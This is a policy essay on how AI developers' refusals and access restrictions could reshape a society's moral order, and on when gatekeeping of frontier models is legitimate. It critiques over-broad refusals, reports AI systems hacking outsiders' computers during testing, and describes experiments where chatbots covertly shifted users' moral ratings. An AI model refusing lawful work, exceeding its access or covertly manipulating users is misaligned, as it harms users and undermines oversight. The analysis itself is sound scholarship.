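Decisions about individual requests could change a whole society through five processes. One is the interpretation of vague terms such as "harassment", "hate" and "dignity". Suppose a usage policy contains 20 of them, each with one reading that conservatives prefer and another that progressives prefer. If the people who apply the policy share an outlook, they might choose the same side's reading 18 times and find every choice obvious. Official language can be just as vague, as in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

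Even a uniform change can favour one side. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a theoretical paper, imagines a developer that makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. If anger about policing had been labelled unsafe more often than anger about taxation in the training data, the change would mute complaints about policing more, even though the developer intended only optimism. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because they know little about how developers choose such settings or how often they change them.

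People may also take a refusal as a moral judgment. Unlike a locked door, an AI system usually refuses in words, often including ones like "harmful" or "inappropriate". A user may conclude that decent people don't ask for such things. The real reason could be legal caution or a classifier's mistake, but the user often can't tell.

The critic Jooyeol Kim makes a related argument in *Moral AI, Gated Access*. He thinks Anthropic's moral language makes its usage limits and partner-only releases easier to accept, and would do so even if the company were entirely sincere. The public choices he cites as evidence show that the moral language and the restrictions appeared together, but not that anyone's expectations changed as a result. He also cites a report that Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the people who downloaded it may already have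 approved of the company's stance.

Groups that comply with the enforcer's interpretation may also become more capable, and then more influential, than groups that don't. This process depends heavily on numbers, which the next part covers.

Dissent can also become harder. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody knows in advance which ways of life are good, and that people find out through "experiments in living", in which some try something unusual and everyone can see how it turns out. Someone who founds an odd school or a new church today needs leaflets, accounts and legal forms. If AI systems do most of this work for other people but refuse to help with unfamiliar causes, the first people to try something new are at the greatest disadvantage.

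A developer can't easily avoid favoring one group's values by following public opinion. In 1960, every American state had a law against sodomy. An AI system that refused to promote conduct that most people then considered illegal or immoral would not have written a pamphlet for a gay rights group. The group could still have written its own pamphlet, as such groups did, so the harm depends on how much people rely on AI.

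The last process is entrenchment. Once fewer people defend a practice, the next generation of reviewers grows up thinking that hardly anyone approves of it. Developers may train new models on text written with help from older ones, and on ratings from people those older models influenced. The enforcer can then cite public opinion to support its interpretation of the moral order, and may not realise that its enforcement helped to produce that opinion.

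### A small difference in growth

Suppose a society contains two groups with equal resources. One accepts the enforcer's terms and, with full use of AI, grows by 5% a year. The other rejects them and grows by 2%. After *t* years:

*share of the faster group = 1.05ᵗ ÷ (1.05ᵗ + 1.02ᵗ)*

After 25 years, the first group has 3.39 times its original resources and the second has 1.64 times, so their shares are about 67% and 33%. Both groups are much richer and nobody in either has changed their views, but the first group can now pay for about twice as many campaigns, schools and newspapers as the second.

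The result depends on how large the difference is and how long it lasts. In this table, the faster group always grows by 5%.

| Slower group's growth | Faster group's share after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52% | 56% | 62% |
| 3% | 55% | 62% | 72% |
| 2% | 57% | 67% | 81% |

All these rates are invented, and a gap of three percentage points between them for 25 years is a strong assumption. A delay in access would not produce it. If the second group got every new model four months late but otherwise grew at the same 5%, it would stay about 1.6% behind, with the shares at 50.4% and 49.6%. To fall further behind, the second group must keep missing out on something that raises growth.

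Ordinary refusals rarely have that effect. A cartoonist who can't get AI to help him draw prophets can still use it for his taxes and his website. A growth gap is more likely if a group loses all access after one breach, or if a community objects to the terms so strongly that it avoids AI altogether. Members of a group can also accept the terms, take the benefits and keep their convictions. If many do, resources will go to people who behave as the enforcer wants but don't necessarily agree with it.

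### What court rulings do to norms

The best evidence that an enforcer can change norms comes from law. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), Sunstein distinguishes law's direct control of behaviour from its role in "making statements". He argues that governments may legitimately use such statements to change norms unless the consequences are bad, and acknowledges that much depends on empirical questions.

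In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Robert Cooter argues that by expressing social values, a law can tip a system of norms into a new equilibrium without changing anyone's individual values. The 100 people in the example went from speaking to silence in much the same way. Cooter also argues that people internalise a norm, so that breaking it feels bad, when the commitment gives them an advantage. A cartoonist might do better if clients could see that he sincerely disapproved of mocking religion, and he might gradually come to disapprove of it.

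Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, tested whether expecting a court ruling changes people's perception of social norms, their own convictions, or both. Before the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2015, they showed some people a made-up expert opinion that such a ruling was very likely, and told others it was very unlikely. Those told it was very likely perceived more public support for gay marriage and also became more supportive themselves.

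The real ruling had a narrower effect, as people perceived more public support for same-sex marriage afterwards but did not change their own attitudes. The researchers questioned 1,063 people in five rounds before and after the ruling. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that perceptions shifted regardless of political ideology. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Margaret Tankard explains that a personal opinion is tied to a person's other views, such as religious ones, which keep it stable.

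The Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which removed the constitutional right to abortion against majority opinion, had the opposite effect. Clark, Paluck and colleagues found in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* that people then thought more Americans supported legal abortion, by 2.4 percentage points among those interviewed repeatedly. This change in perceived norms was half as large as the one after the marriage ruling, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* Moral opposition to abortion did not change. Belief in the Court's legitimacy fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose by about 8 among Republicans.

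Clark and colleagues think heavy coverage of the opposition explains the difference. People seem to infer what others believe from a ruling only when they lack better evidence, such as polls and protests. But *Dobbs* did shift one factual belief. The case concerned a 15-week limit, and afterwards the average estimate of when a fetus could survive outside the womb fell from above 15 weeks to below. An enforcer that sets a limit may therefore influence people's factual beliefs even when they reject its values.

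People's convictions may change over longer periods. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study that linked legalisation by American states to a fall in anti-gay bias, which was sharper where states passed the laws themselves. Attitudes in the states that acted early may already have been changing faster, so the laws may not have caused the whole difference. But the pattern fits the view in Nadler's *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (2017) that people respond to law partly as members of groups they care about, so they might give more weight to a decision by their own legislature than to one from a distant court.

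It is hard to say how far any of this applies to AI. An AI's refusal should be a much weaker clue to what other people think than a Supreme Court ruling, which is famous and comes from a body that many people regard as speaking for the country. A refusal happens in private, and few people think a software company speaks for their neighbours. But there can be millions of refusals, and hardly any appear in the news, so users miss the coverage of opposition that seems to have corrected people's impressions after *Dobbs*.

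### Experiments on AI and opinion

AI can change people's opinions when someone instructs it to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade others on British policy questions in written conversations. AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

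AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply quickly. When the researchers limited AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, it did no better than debaters they had coached. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month, so a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4.

These findings support the idea that compliant groups could gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so a campaign might beat rivals who have a stronger case. At the reported rates, a campaign that used AI to talk to 10,000 opponents would convert about 4,800 of them, while one that used skilled people would convert 2,400 to 3,400. But the experiments used six models from four developers, so a campaign that one developer turned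 away could probably find another persuasive model unless all of them refused.

Moral judgments may be open to influence too, although the evidence is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then secretly tried to change some of their ratings. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings fell when it argued for leniency, but the change was smaller. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that did not discuss morality.

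The participants were mostly of student age and were recruited through adverts and emails at one university in Hong Kong, and only 26 contributed to the result on stricter standards. The chatbot also always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway when people repeat them. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further checks that they say rule out this drift as the explanation, but a larger study that randomly assigned the direction in which the chatbot pushed would be more convincing.

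People can also change their views when no one argues with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found that a biased writing assistant built on GPT-3 changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested this again in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' stated attitudes moved toward the views the assistant was biased toward. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning participants about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

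Warnings did reduce AI persuasion in a different setting. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 when the researchers first told participants that the model was biased against their party. The warned participants also wrote and argued more. Naaman's warnings did not accuse the AI of siding with a political opponent, which may explain the different result. Suspicion therefore limits an enforcer's influence among people who see it as hostile, but most of the effect remained even then.

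These experiments measured what people believed after AI argued with them or suggested wording, but not what people think others approve of after AI refuses to help them, which is the central step in the claim about moral order. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by randomly assigning people a system that helps with a contested request, one that refuses without comment, or one that refuses on moral grounds, then asking them to estimate how many of their fellow citizens approve of the request. They would need to repeat this over months of ordinary use to learn whether any effect builds up.

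AI-assisted writing could also distort readers' perceptions of social norms. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates whether using AI changes how readers see a writer's views. If AI made many writers sound more moderate than they were, for example, readers would underestimate how many people hold strong opinions, even without any refusals.

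### Whose values the models express

Enforcement can shift a moral order toward one group only if the enforcer's values differ from other people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The average mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human ratings leaned left, and the models reflected the views of people over 65 particularly poorly. In the same year, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model's default answers to international surveys were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably move the answers toward the opinions of its speakers.

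Developers have since replaced all those models, so the details may no longer hold. DiGiuseppe and Robison still report that recent research finds models tend to lean left when discussing American politics, and they cite other work that found gender and racial bias in summaries of political news. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that even supposedly neutral models carry systematic political and moral biases, and that a writing assistant must always choose which arguments and examples to offer. A developer can reduce a slant, but its model can't offer every framing at once.

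President Trump responded to the perceived slant with an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That is a reasonable goal, but "neutral" is a contested term, and the administration decides what it means for federal purchases. If developers adjusted their models for everyone in order to keep government customers, people who had not voted for the administration would also be using models that follow its idea of neutrality.

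A model's opinions also may not match its enforcement. A model could lean left on taxes and still help conservatives and progressives equally often with the same requests, just as a judge with strong political views can apply a law fairly. Opinion surveys give a reason to suspect that enforcement favors one side, but showing that it does requires matched requests, like those in the previous section.

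### Payment companies and game shops

A 2025 dispute over video games shows how far an enforcer's influence can spread through an industry that disagrees with it. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July, Valve, whose shop Steam dominates the market for computer games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many sexual games. Its small rival Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them.

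Mastercard denied responsibility, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game shops, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with the payment processors, which rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games and cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its brand. Both accounts could be accurate. If a network writes a vague rule, a processor may interpret it cautiously for fear of losing the network, and a shop may be even more cautious for fear of losing the processor. A lawful game can then be restricted without anyone in the chain deciding that it is immoral.

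Nearly everyone agrees that shops should not sell illegal material, but the enforcement also covered lawful games, including many the campaign had never mentioned. The shops' behaviour changed within days. Itch.io soon began to restore free adult games, which suggests that it was worried about payments and had not changed its mind about the content. Many players protested with petitions and calls to the card companies, so there is little sign that they came to see the games as wrong. As in *Dobbs*, publicity may have made people think that more of the public opposed the restriction.

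The case is therefore good evidence that a gatekeeper can change behaviour without changing convictions, but much weaker evidence of a change in the moral order, which would take longer to appear. If developers stop making such games because they can't sell them, people who start playing in ten years may assume that hardly anyone ever wanted them.

### Objections to the claim

Every legal order enforces some values. Whether a country bans or permits polygamy, its law favours a particular view of marriage. No enforcer can avoid this, so the complaint against AI developers in particular is about who gains when the law has left a question open. If a legislature has deliberately allowed satirical cartoons and the main AI systems won't draw them, the developers have partly undone its decision. They may do this in dozens of countries at once, some of which would have decided differently.

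Groups with different values share some norms, and enforcing those norms does not push any of these groups toward another's values. For example, almost nobody wants AI to help people make biological weapons. A Catholic may oppose such weapons because they kill innocent people, a utilitarian because they cause suffering, and a nationalist because they endanger his country. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for this kind of agreement, in which people with different religions and moral theories support the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

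This reply is convincing for the ban's central cases but not for borderline ones. A filter that blocks instructions for making a deadly virus may also block a vaccine researcher's questions, and people differ about how much medical progress they would give up for safety. But these disagreements are more about risk than morality, and they don't follow religious or party lines. The claim about moral order applies mainly to the rest of a usage policy, such as the rules on sex, politics and insult, where different groups' values overlap much less.

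Competition between providers may preserve variety, since users can leave a developer whose morals they dislike. But *Universal Moral Core Principle 2*, an essay on power and responsibility, warns that competition does not eliminate power when only a few people matter. Rivals can also depend on the same companies. The game shops Steam and Itch.io relied on the same card networks and restricted similar games in the same month. AI developers may likewise depend on the same cloud companies, insurers and governments.

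Competition between models can also fail by dividing people. If conservatives all used one model and progressives another, neither group could impose its values on the whole country, but each model might reinforce its own users' expectations and leave the two groups with fewer expectations in common.

A further objection is that unenforced norms favour the strong. If nobody stops people from using AI to write abuse, a well-organised group can send thousands of insulting messages to anyone who disagrees with it. Its targets will fall silent, others will conclude that few people share the targets' views, and the moral order will shift toward the values of the group most willing to be cruel. An enforcer that blocked the abuse would protect the kind of experiment Mill had in mind.

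This may be the best argument for enforcement, and it means that a developer that does nothing also affects the moral order. But only someone powerful can protect the weak. People want logs, monitoring and shutdown powers in order to control AI agents. Nguyen (2026) argues in *Who May Command?* that if one laboratory, company, ministry or alliance held them all, this safety machinery would become a new centre of unaccountable power. The protected group would then have to hope that the enforcer's values did not change.

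### What power does to those who hold it

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) doubts that they would. His title refers to the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts whoever uses it. Most people have both generous and selfish desires, and society rewards the generous ones. It's hard to hide one's real motives from everybody all the time, so people often find it easier to become more decent than to pretend. Dependence on others therefore shapes what people want as well as how they behave.

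Great power insulates people from this pressure. Others can no longer reward or punish them much, and may stop telling them unwelcome things. Powerful people may have done something slightly unethical to gain or keep their position, and may then find reasons why it was right. People willing to act that way are also more likely to end up in charge. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same applies to companies and other institutions.

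The argument suggests that a gatekeeper's initial values are a poor guide to its later ones. Suppose a developer begins with a narrow rule against political harassment. Customers who depend on the developer don't complain about borderline refusals, so it hears mostly praise. A few years later, it may sincerely believe that criticism of its own policies is harassment. Its enforcement would then shift the moral order toward values that even its founders did not hold when they wrote the rule.

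Cotton-Barratt describes his essay as deliberately one-sided, and says he formed this picture by thinking it through and questioning language models about well-known theories. His account of human behaviour is plausible but not based on measurement. Today's AI companies also face considerable outside pressure. They compete for customers and staff, journalists investigate them, and governments can overrule them, as Anthropic found in June 2026. As a partial remedy, Cotton-Barratt suggests having several competing projects that could punish one another's misconduct, though he worries that they might collude.

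### When a shift becomes permanent

Moral orders have always shifted, and most shifts have been reversible. Rulers die and their successors want something else, officials lose interest in the founders' aims, and foreign powers or rebels overthrow governments. The 67% share in the growth example would not end the argument between the two groups, because the smaller group could still persuade people, recover its access or outgrow its rival later.

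In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, could remove these sources of change. This could lead to lock-in, in which a set of values or rulers becomes very hard to replace, possibly for good. A digital system does not age, and its owners can store exact copies of it in many places. If one copy began to interpret its goals differently, the others could detect the change and restore that copy. An institution run by such systems would need no human successors and could pursue the same detailed values for as long as it survived.

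The institution would also have to survive attack. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It might then last for millions of years, and possibly much longer. The argument assumes that people can build AGI and reliably give it the goals they intend. If they could build AGI but not reliably set its goals, the institution might preserve values that nobody holds.

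Biased enforcement could influence which values people choose to make permanent, even without a coup, though it would not make those values permanent by itself. If a few decades of refusals had left one group richer and its opponents silent, a world conference might adopt that group's values with hardly any dissent, and the delegates might sincerely see the result as a consensus. Cotton-Barratt similarly worries that centralised power could lead the world to commit to one vision of the future without deep reflection by people of many different views.

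How likely this is depends on conditions that nobody can estimate well, including whether anyone would agree to create such an institution. But the possibility raises the potential harm from an error. A biased reading of "harassment" does harm only for the years in which it applies if people can still reverse it, but if it becomes part of a system that no one can amend, it harms everyone who lives later, none of whom will have had a chance to object.

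## When control over access is justified

Gatekeepers can also prevent disasters, and some disasters would be as permanent as lock-in. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (inventions that help people) or grey (inventions that both help and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

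### The case for restriction

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, using little more than glass, metal and an electric current. Almost everyone would have refused to do it, but each city's survival would have depended on millions of people all refusing. Bostrom thinks civilisation in its present condition probably couldn't survive such a discovery, because police can't reliably stop individuals before they act, no world authority can make states cooperate, and at least a few people want to cause destruction. He leaves open whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered.

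A small calculation shows why the number of people with access matters. If *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has the same small chance *p* of doing so in a given year, then:

*chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it alone to cause serious harm, the chance that at least one of them does so is 0.02% a year with 200 people, 1% with 10,000 and 63% with a million. This danger grows with every person who could act alone, whereas a coup gets harder as more people have to take part.

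AI could create a danger of this kind by giving an ordinary person the skills of an expert virologist. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks that Mythos had revealed. He compared frontier models to aircraft and medicines, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if their makers are careless.

Some restrictions need to last only long enough for defenders to prepare. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the owners can repair 100 a week. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they can start on all 1,000. If defenders get it six weeks earlier, 400 flaws remain, and if they get it ten weeks earlier, none do. The real benefit is smaller, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was and many users take months to install it. Third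 Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends giving each model to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first.

Defenders need much longer to prepare for a biological virus. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) warns that surveillance systems, stockpiles and the capacity to respond to an attack take years to build.

Restriction is also easier to reverse than publication. A developer that withholds a model can still release it after learning that it is harmless, but can't take the weights back once it has published them. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

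Taken to its conclusion, Bostrom's argument supports far more control than keeping a few capabilities out of public hands. He considers a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop a catastrophe in time, and he recognises that a tyrant could misuse it. Restricting access to a few capabilities is much less intrusive, and if it works, governments have less reason to watch everybody.

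### The case for wide access

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks restricting access to AI models would create the kind of danger it is meant to prevent. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) notes that a frontier model, like a computer or a pen, has too many uses for anyone to guarantee that it will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a limited service. The few people with the full model would then have far more power than everyone else. Anyone who wanted to compete with them would have to train or steal a model, so the most powerful technology would end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous. The board that issued licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

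Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of who may develop it. An organisation that wanted to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and in some cases pass a safety check first. If criminals could use a DNA printer to make a dangerous virus, he would secure the printers, which would be hard, but much easier than policing the world's computers.

In 2023, Howard put the price of training a competitive model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. By 2026 the full cost had reached billions, so fewer organisations can get around a restriction by training their own model, but those that already have the models have a larger advantage over everyone else. Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do harm only when someone uses them. Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*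 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outsiders' computers during testing. Howard could count testing as use, but a rule that applied only once a product reached customers would still have come too late for the victims.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that a handful of companies are deciding who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. When Anthropic drew criticism for a policy of silently weakening some answers, he thought its real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make.

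Konwinski also argues that wide access makes technology safer. Medicine and aviation improved because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. In contrast, the universities that produced much of the science behind today's AI can hardly get access to the best systems. He compares AI with the early internet, whose open protocols let anyone build on it without permission. The comparison supports his point about innovation better than his point about safety, since that openness also let criminals reach millions of victims.

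Konwinski, who does not want "openness at all costs", proposes a research commons where scientists could work without joining a private company. It would have frontier-scale computing power, state-of-the-art models, and public and charitable money. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. People who favour restriction could accept much of this proposal, because researchers could study a dangerous model on the commons' own machines without anyone publishing its weights. But the commons' managers would have to decide who may use those machines, so they too would control access.

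### The facts in dispute

Howard and Konwinski fear catastrophes too, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. Much of their disagreement with one another comes from different beliefs about facts, beginning with whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Howard points out that most people would use the strongest models to create and protect. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle the question:

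*expected catastrophes = N × p × (1 − share of attempts that defenders stop)*

If access widens from 10,000 people to a million, the number of attempts at misuse rises a hundredfold. Defenders who stopped 90% of attempts before must now stop 99.9% to keep the risk the same. They might manage this with software, because one repair can protect every copy of a program. It seems much less likely with a contagious virus, because immunity can't be sent out to everyone like a software update.

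The second disputed fact is how long a restriction remains effective. A delay of about four months before an open-weight model of similar ability appears would be valuable for repairing software but nearly useless for building defences that take years. Howard's supporters conclude that restriction is futile, while some of their opponents conclude that it must cover open-weight developers as well.

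People also disagree about how much a model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, as the government and Anthropic did over Fable. Experiments can partly answer this. If volunteers with a model do no better at a realistic laboratory task than volunteers with a search engine, restricting the model protects nobody from that danger. Gatekeepers' behavior is harder to predict, because a few years of good conduct by AI companies is weak evidence of what they would do with much more power.

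The case for restricting access depends on the capability, so a single policy for all AI is likely to be wrong. The case is very strong for help with making a contagious virus, moderate and temporary for finding software flaws, and weak for most of what people ask AI to do.

### Eight tests of legitimate control

Even a justified restriction can leave the gatekeeper with arbitrary power. Suppose a small security firm applies for access to a restricted model and is refused. To contest the refusal, the firm needs published criteria, reasons for the decision, a way to appeal, rules that are made and enforced by different people, and the same treatment as similar firms. The firm may still lose unfairly, but the harm is smaller if the restriction is narrow and has an end date, and if the gatekeeper's own access is limited.

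Published criteria stop a gatekeeper from inventing a rule after seeing who has applied, but they also help attackers disguise themselves. Suppose 1,000 honest firms and ten disguised attackers apply. Under secret criteria, reviewers wrongly refuse 200 honest firms and let in one attacker. Under published criteria, all applicants prepare better, so reviewers refuse 50 honest firms and let in three attackers. Publishing the criteria therefore gives access to 150 more honest firms and two more attackers. That may be acceptable for a tool that finds software flaws, but it would be terrible for a tool that designs viruses.

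A gatekeeper can avoid much of this problem by publishing its requirements but not the warning signs it looks for. Banks, for example, list the documents a customer needs but don't reveal what makes them suspect money laundering. The same approach works for testing models. Taylor, who set up the government's testing centre, CAISI, and now runs an AI company, wants the government to check powerful systems against public safety benchmarks. Developers can train a model on questions they have seen, so a tester should publish what a test measures and the pass mark but keep some questions secret.

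Giving applicants the reasons for a decision lets them correct mistakes and makes it harder for the gatekeeper to hide a grudge. It also takes staff time and can expose a confidential source. When a source is at risk, the gatekeeper can give the applicant a summary and show the full reasons to a judge.

An appeal corrects errors that the gatekeeper would rather not admit, but it causes delay. In an emergency, the gatekeeper could act first and defend the decision within days. American law may require a government gatekeeper to do something similar. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that a government limit on publishing models or offering them through an API would be an administrative prior restraint, in which officials stop expression before it happens. Film censorship is another prior restraint, and the Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that the censor must promptly go to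 court and prove that a film is unprotected, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue.

Separating the five tasks, from writing rules to hearing appeals, keeps one body from approving its own reading of a rule. But more people then handle dangerous information, and they take longer to agree. Equal treatment prevents favours to friends and punishment of critics. Checking for equal treatment requires records of similar cases, and strict consistency can make officials repeat an early mistake.

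A narrow scope prevents officials from using a power meant for viruses against political speech, but a new danger may fall outside the list of covered dangers until someone amends it. Officials tend to renew temporary powers out of habit, and an end date forces the gatekeeper to justify the restriction again with current evidence. However, a danger can outlast the end date, and a patient attacker can wait for the restriction to expire.

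The rule against special access addresses the gatekeeper's motive to refuse others, since a company or spy agency that keeps a capability for itself benefits from each refusal. Special access cannot be banned completely, because somebody has to study a dangerous model to defend against it. The gatekeeper could limit this work to named people and specific purposes, and let an outsider read the logs.

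The tests should apply more strictly when people who are refused access have worse alternatives. A government that can make every developer refuse a customer should therefore meet a stricter standard than a single developer with several close rivals.

### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require the testing that companies now do voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the proposal as an early outline with five principles. The first is that developers should assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. Under the second, government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a model's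 release, or its internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei said such decisions must follow a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The remaining principles apply mainly inside the companies. Outside evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could block a model if its capabilities had passed set limits but safeguards had not kept up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. American states could pass stricter rules, and developers that complied would still be liable for harm they caused.

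The waiting period would reduce a developer's special access to its own model. If a company trains a new model every 180 days, a 90-day wait halves the time each model has to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait cuts that time by only about 8%. But the rule covers only research on future models, so the company could still use the new model for other work before customers had it.

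Anthropic's June framework is more specific about how to restrain officials. Among other options, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every remedy, let it act only on listed violations and not on its own view of the risk, and require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Such restraints would matter even more under the November proposal, which would let an agency decide more, including the capability limits, but Congress might grant that power without them.

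### Four arrangements compared

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office examine the model itself, including the source code, when documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Unlike the other arrangements in the table, neither article governs who may use a model.

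| Test | Companies' own tiers | US order of June 2026 | EU Articles 91 and 92 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | In outline | Thresholds and partner rules secret | Yes, in law | If the agency publishes its limits |
| Reasons | No general duty | No enforceable duty | Purpose stated in every request | Depends on the process Congress defines |
| Appeal | To the company, if at all | None under the order | EU courts | Courts, under the June options |
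| Separate tasks | No | No, all within the executive | Partly | Partly |
| Equal treatment | Outsiders can't check | Outsiders can't check | One law for all providers | Required under the June options |
| Narrow scope | Mostly cyber skills | Cyber skills | Broad, but for inspection only | Several dangers and the pace of progress |
| End date | None | 30 days for the preview, none for partner lists | Deadline for each request | 60–90 days for the wait, none fixed for blocks |
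| No special access | No, staff have the model first | No, the government sees it first | Mostly | Partly, through the waiting period |

The companies' tiers fail most of the tests, but this matters less while customers can go to a rival. The June order is voluntary and fairly narrow, yet it gives early access to a government whose spy agency could benefit. The order's secrecy is also hard to defend as necessary. Masnick (2026), in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, calls the plan more or less the same as one the Biden administration worked out in 2023, and that administration published its reporting threshold.

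The EU powers rate best in the table, partly because inspecting a model interferes less with people than withholding it does. They would rate lower if the table included Article 93, which lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Office investigates and the Commission imposes the fines, but the Office is part of the Commission, so the separation of tasks depends heavily on the courts.

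Amodei's proposal could satisfy more of the tests than the June order, but even a good statute would not be enough if officials could bypass it. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI ended through informal negotiation. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. If Congress created a careful licensing process but left export controls available for the same purpose, a Commerce Secretary could ignore the process whenever it was inconvenient. The law would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model's domestic use on safety grounds, perhaps with a short emergency exception.

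### Safety rules as protection from competitors

Many critics think Amodei's proposal is meant to hold back competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the rules would fence in the existing American developers, push foreign models out of the market and put Anthropic's associates in charge of the audits. The article is partisan and makes personal claims about those associates without evidence. It quotes one critic who thinks Amodei wants to keep Anthropic ahead and another who thinks he wants rivals to wait while Anthropic catches up.

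The article's more precise complaint is about the threshold for calling a model "frontier". Draft legislation circulated by Anthropic reportedly sets it at 10²⁵ training calculations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. California and New York set it at 10²⁶. On its own, the lower figure would cover many models that are far from the frontier. But Anthropic's June framework applies only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. If the draft keeps this condition, most start-ups are exempt.

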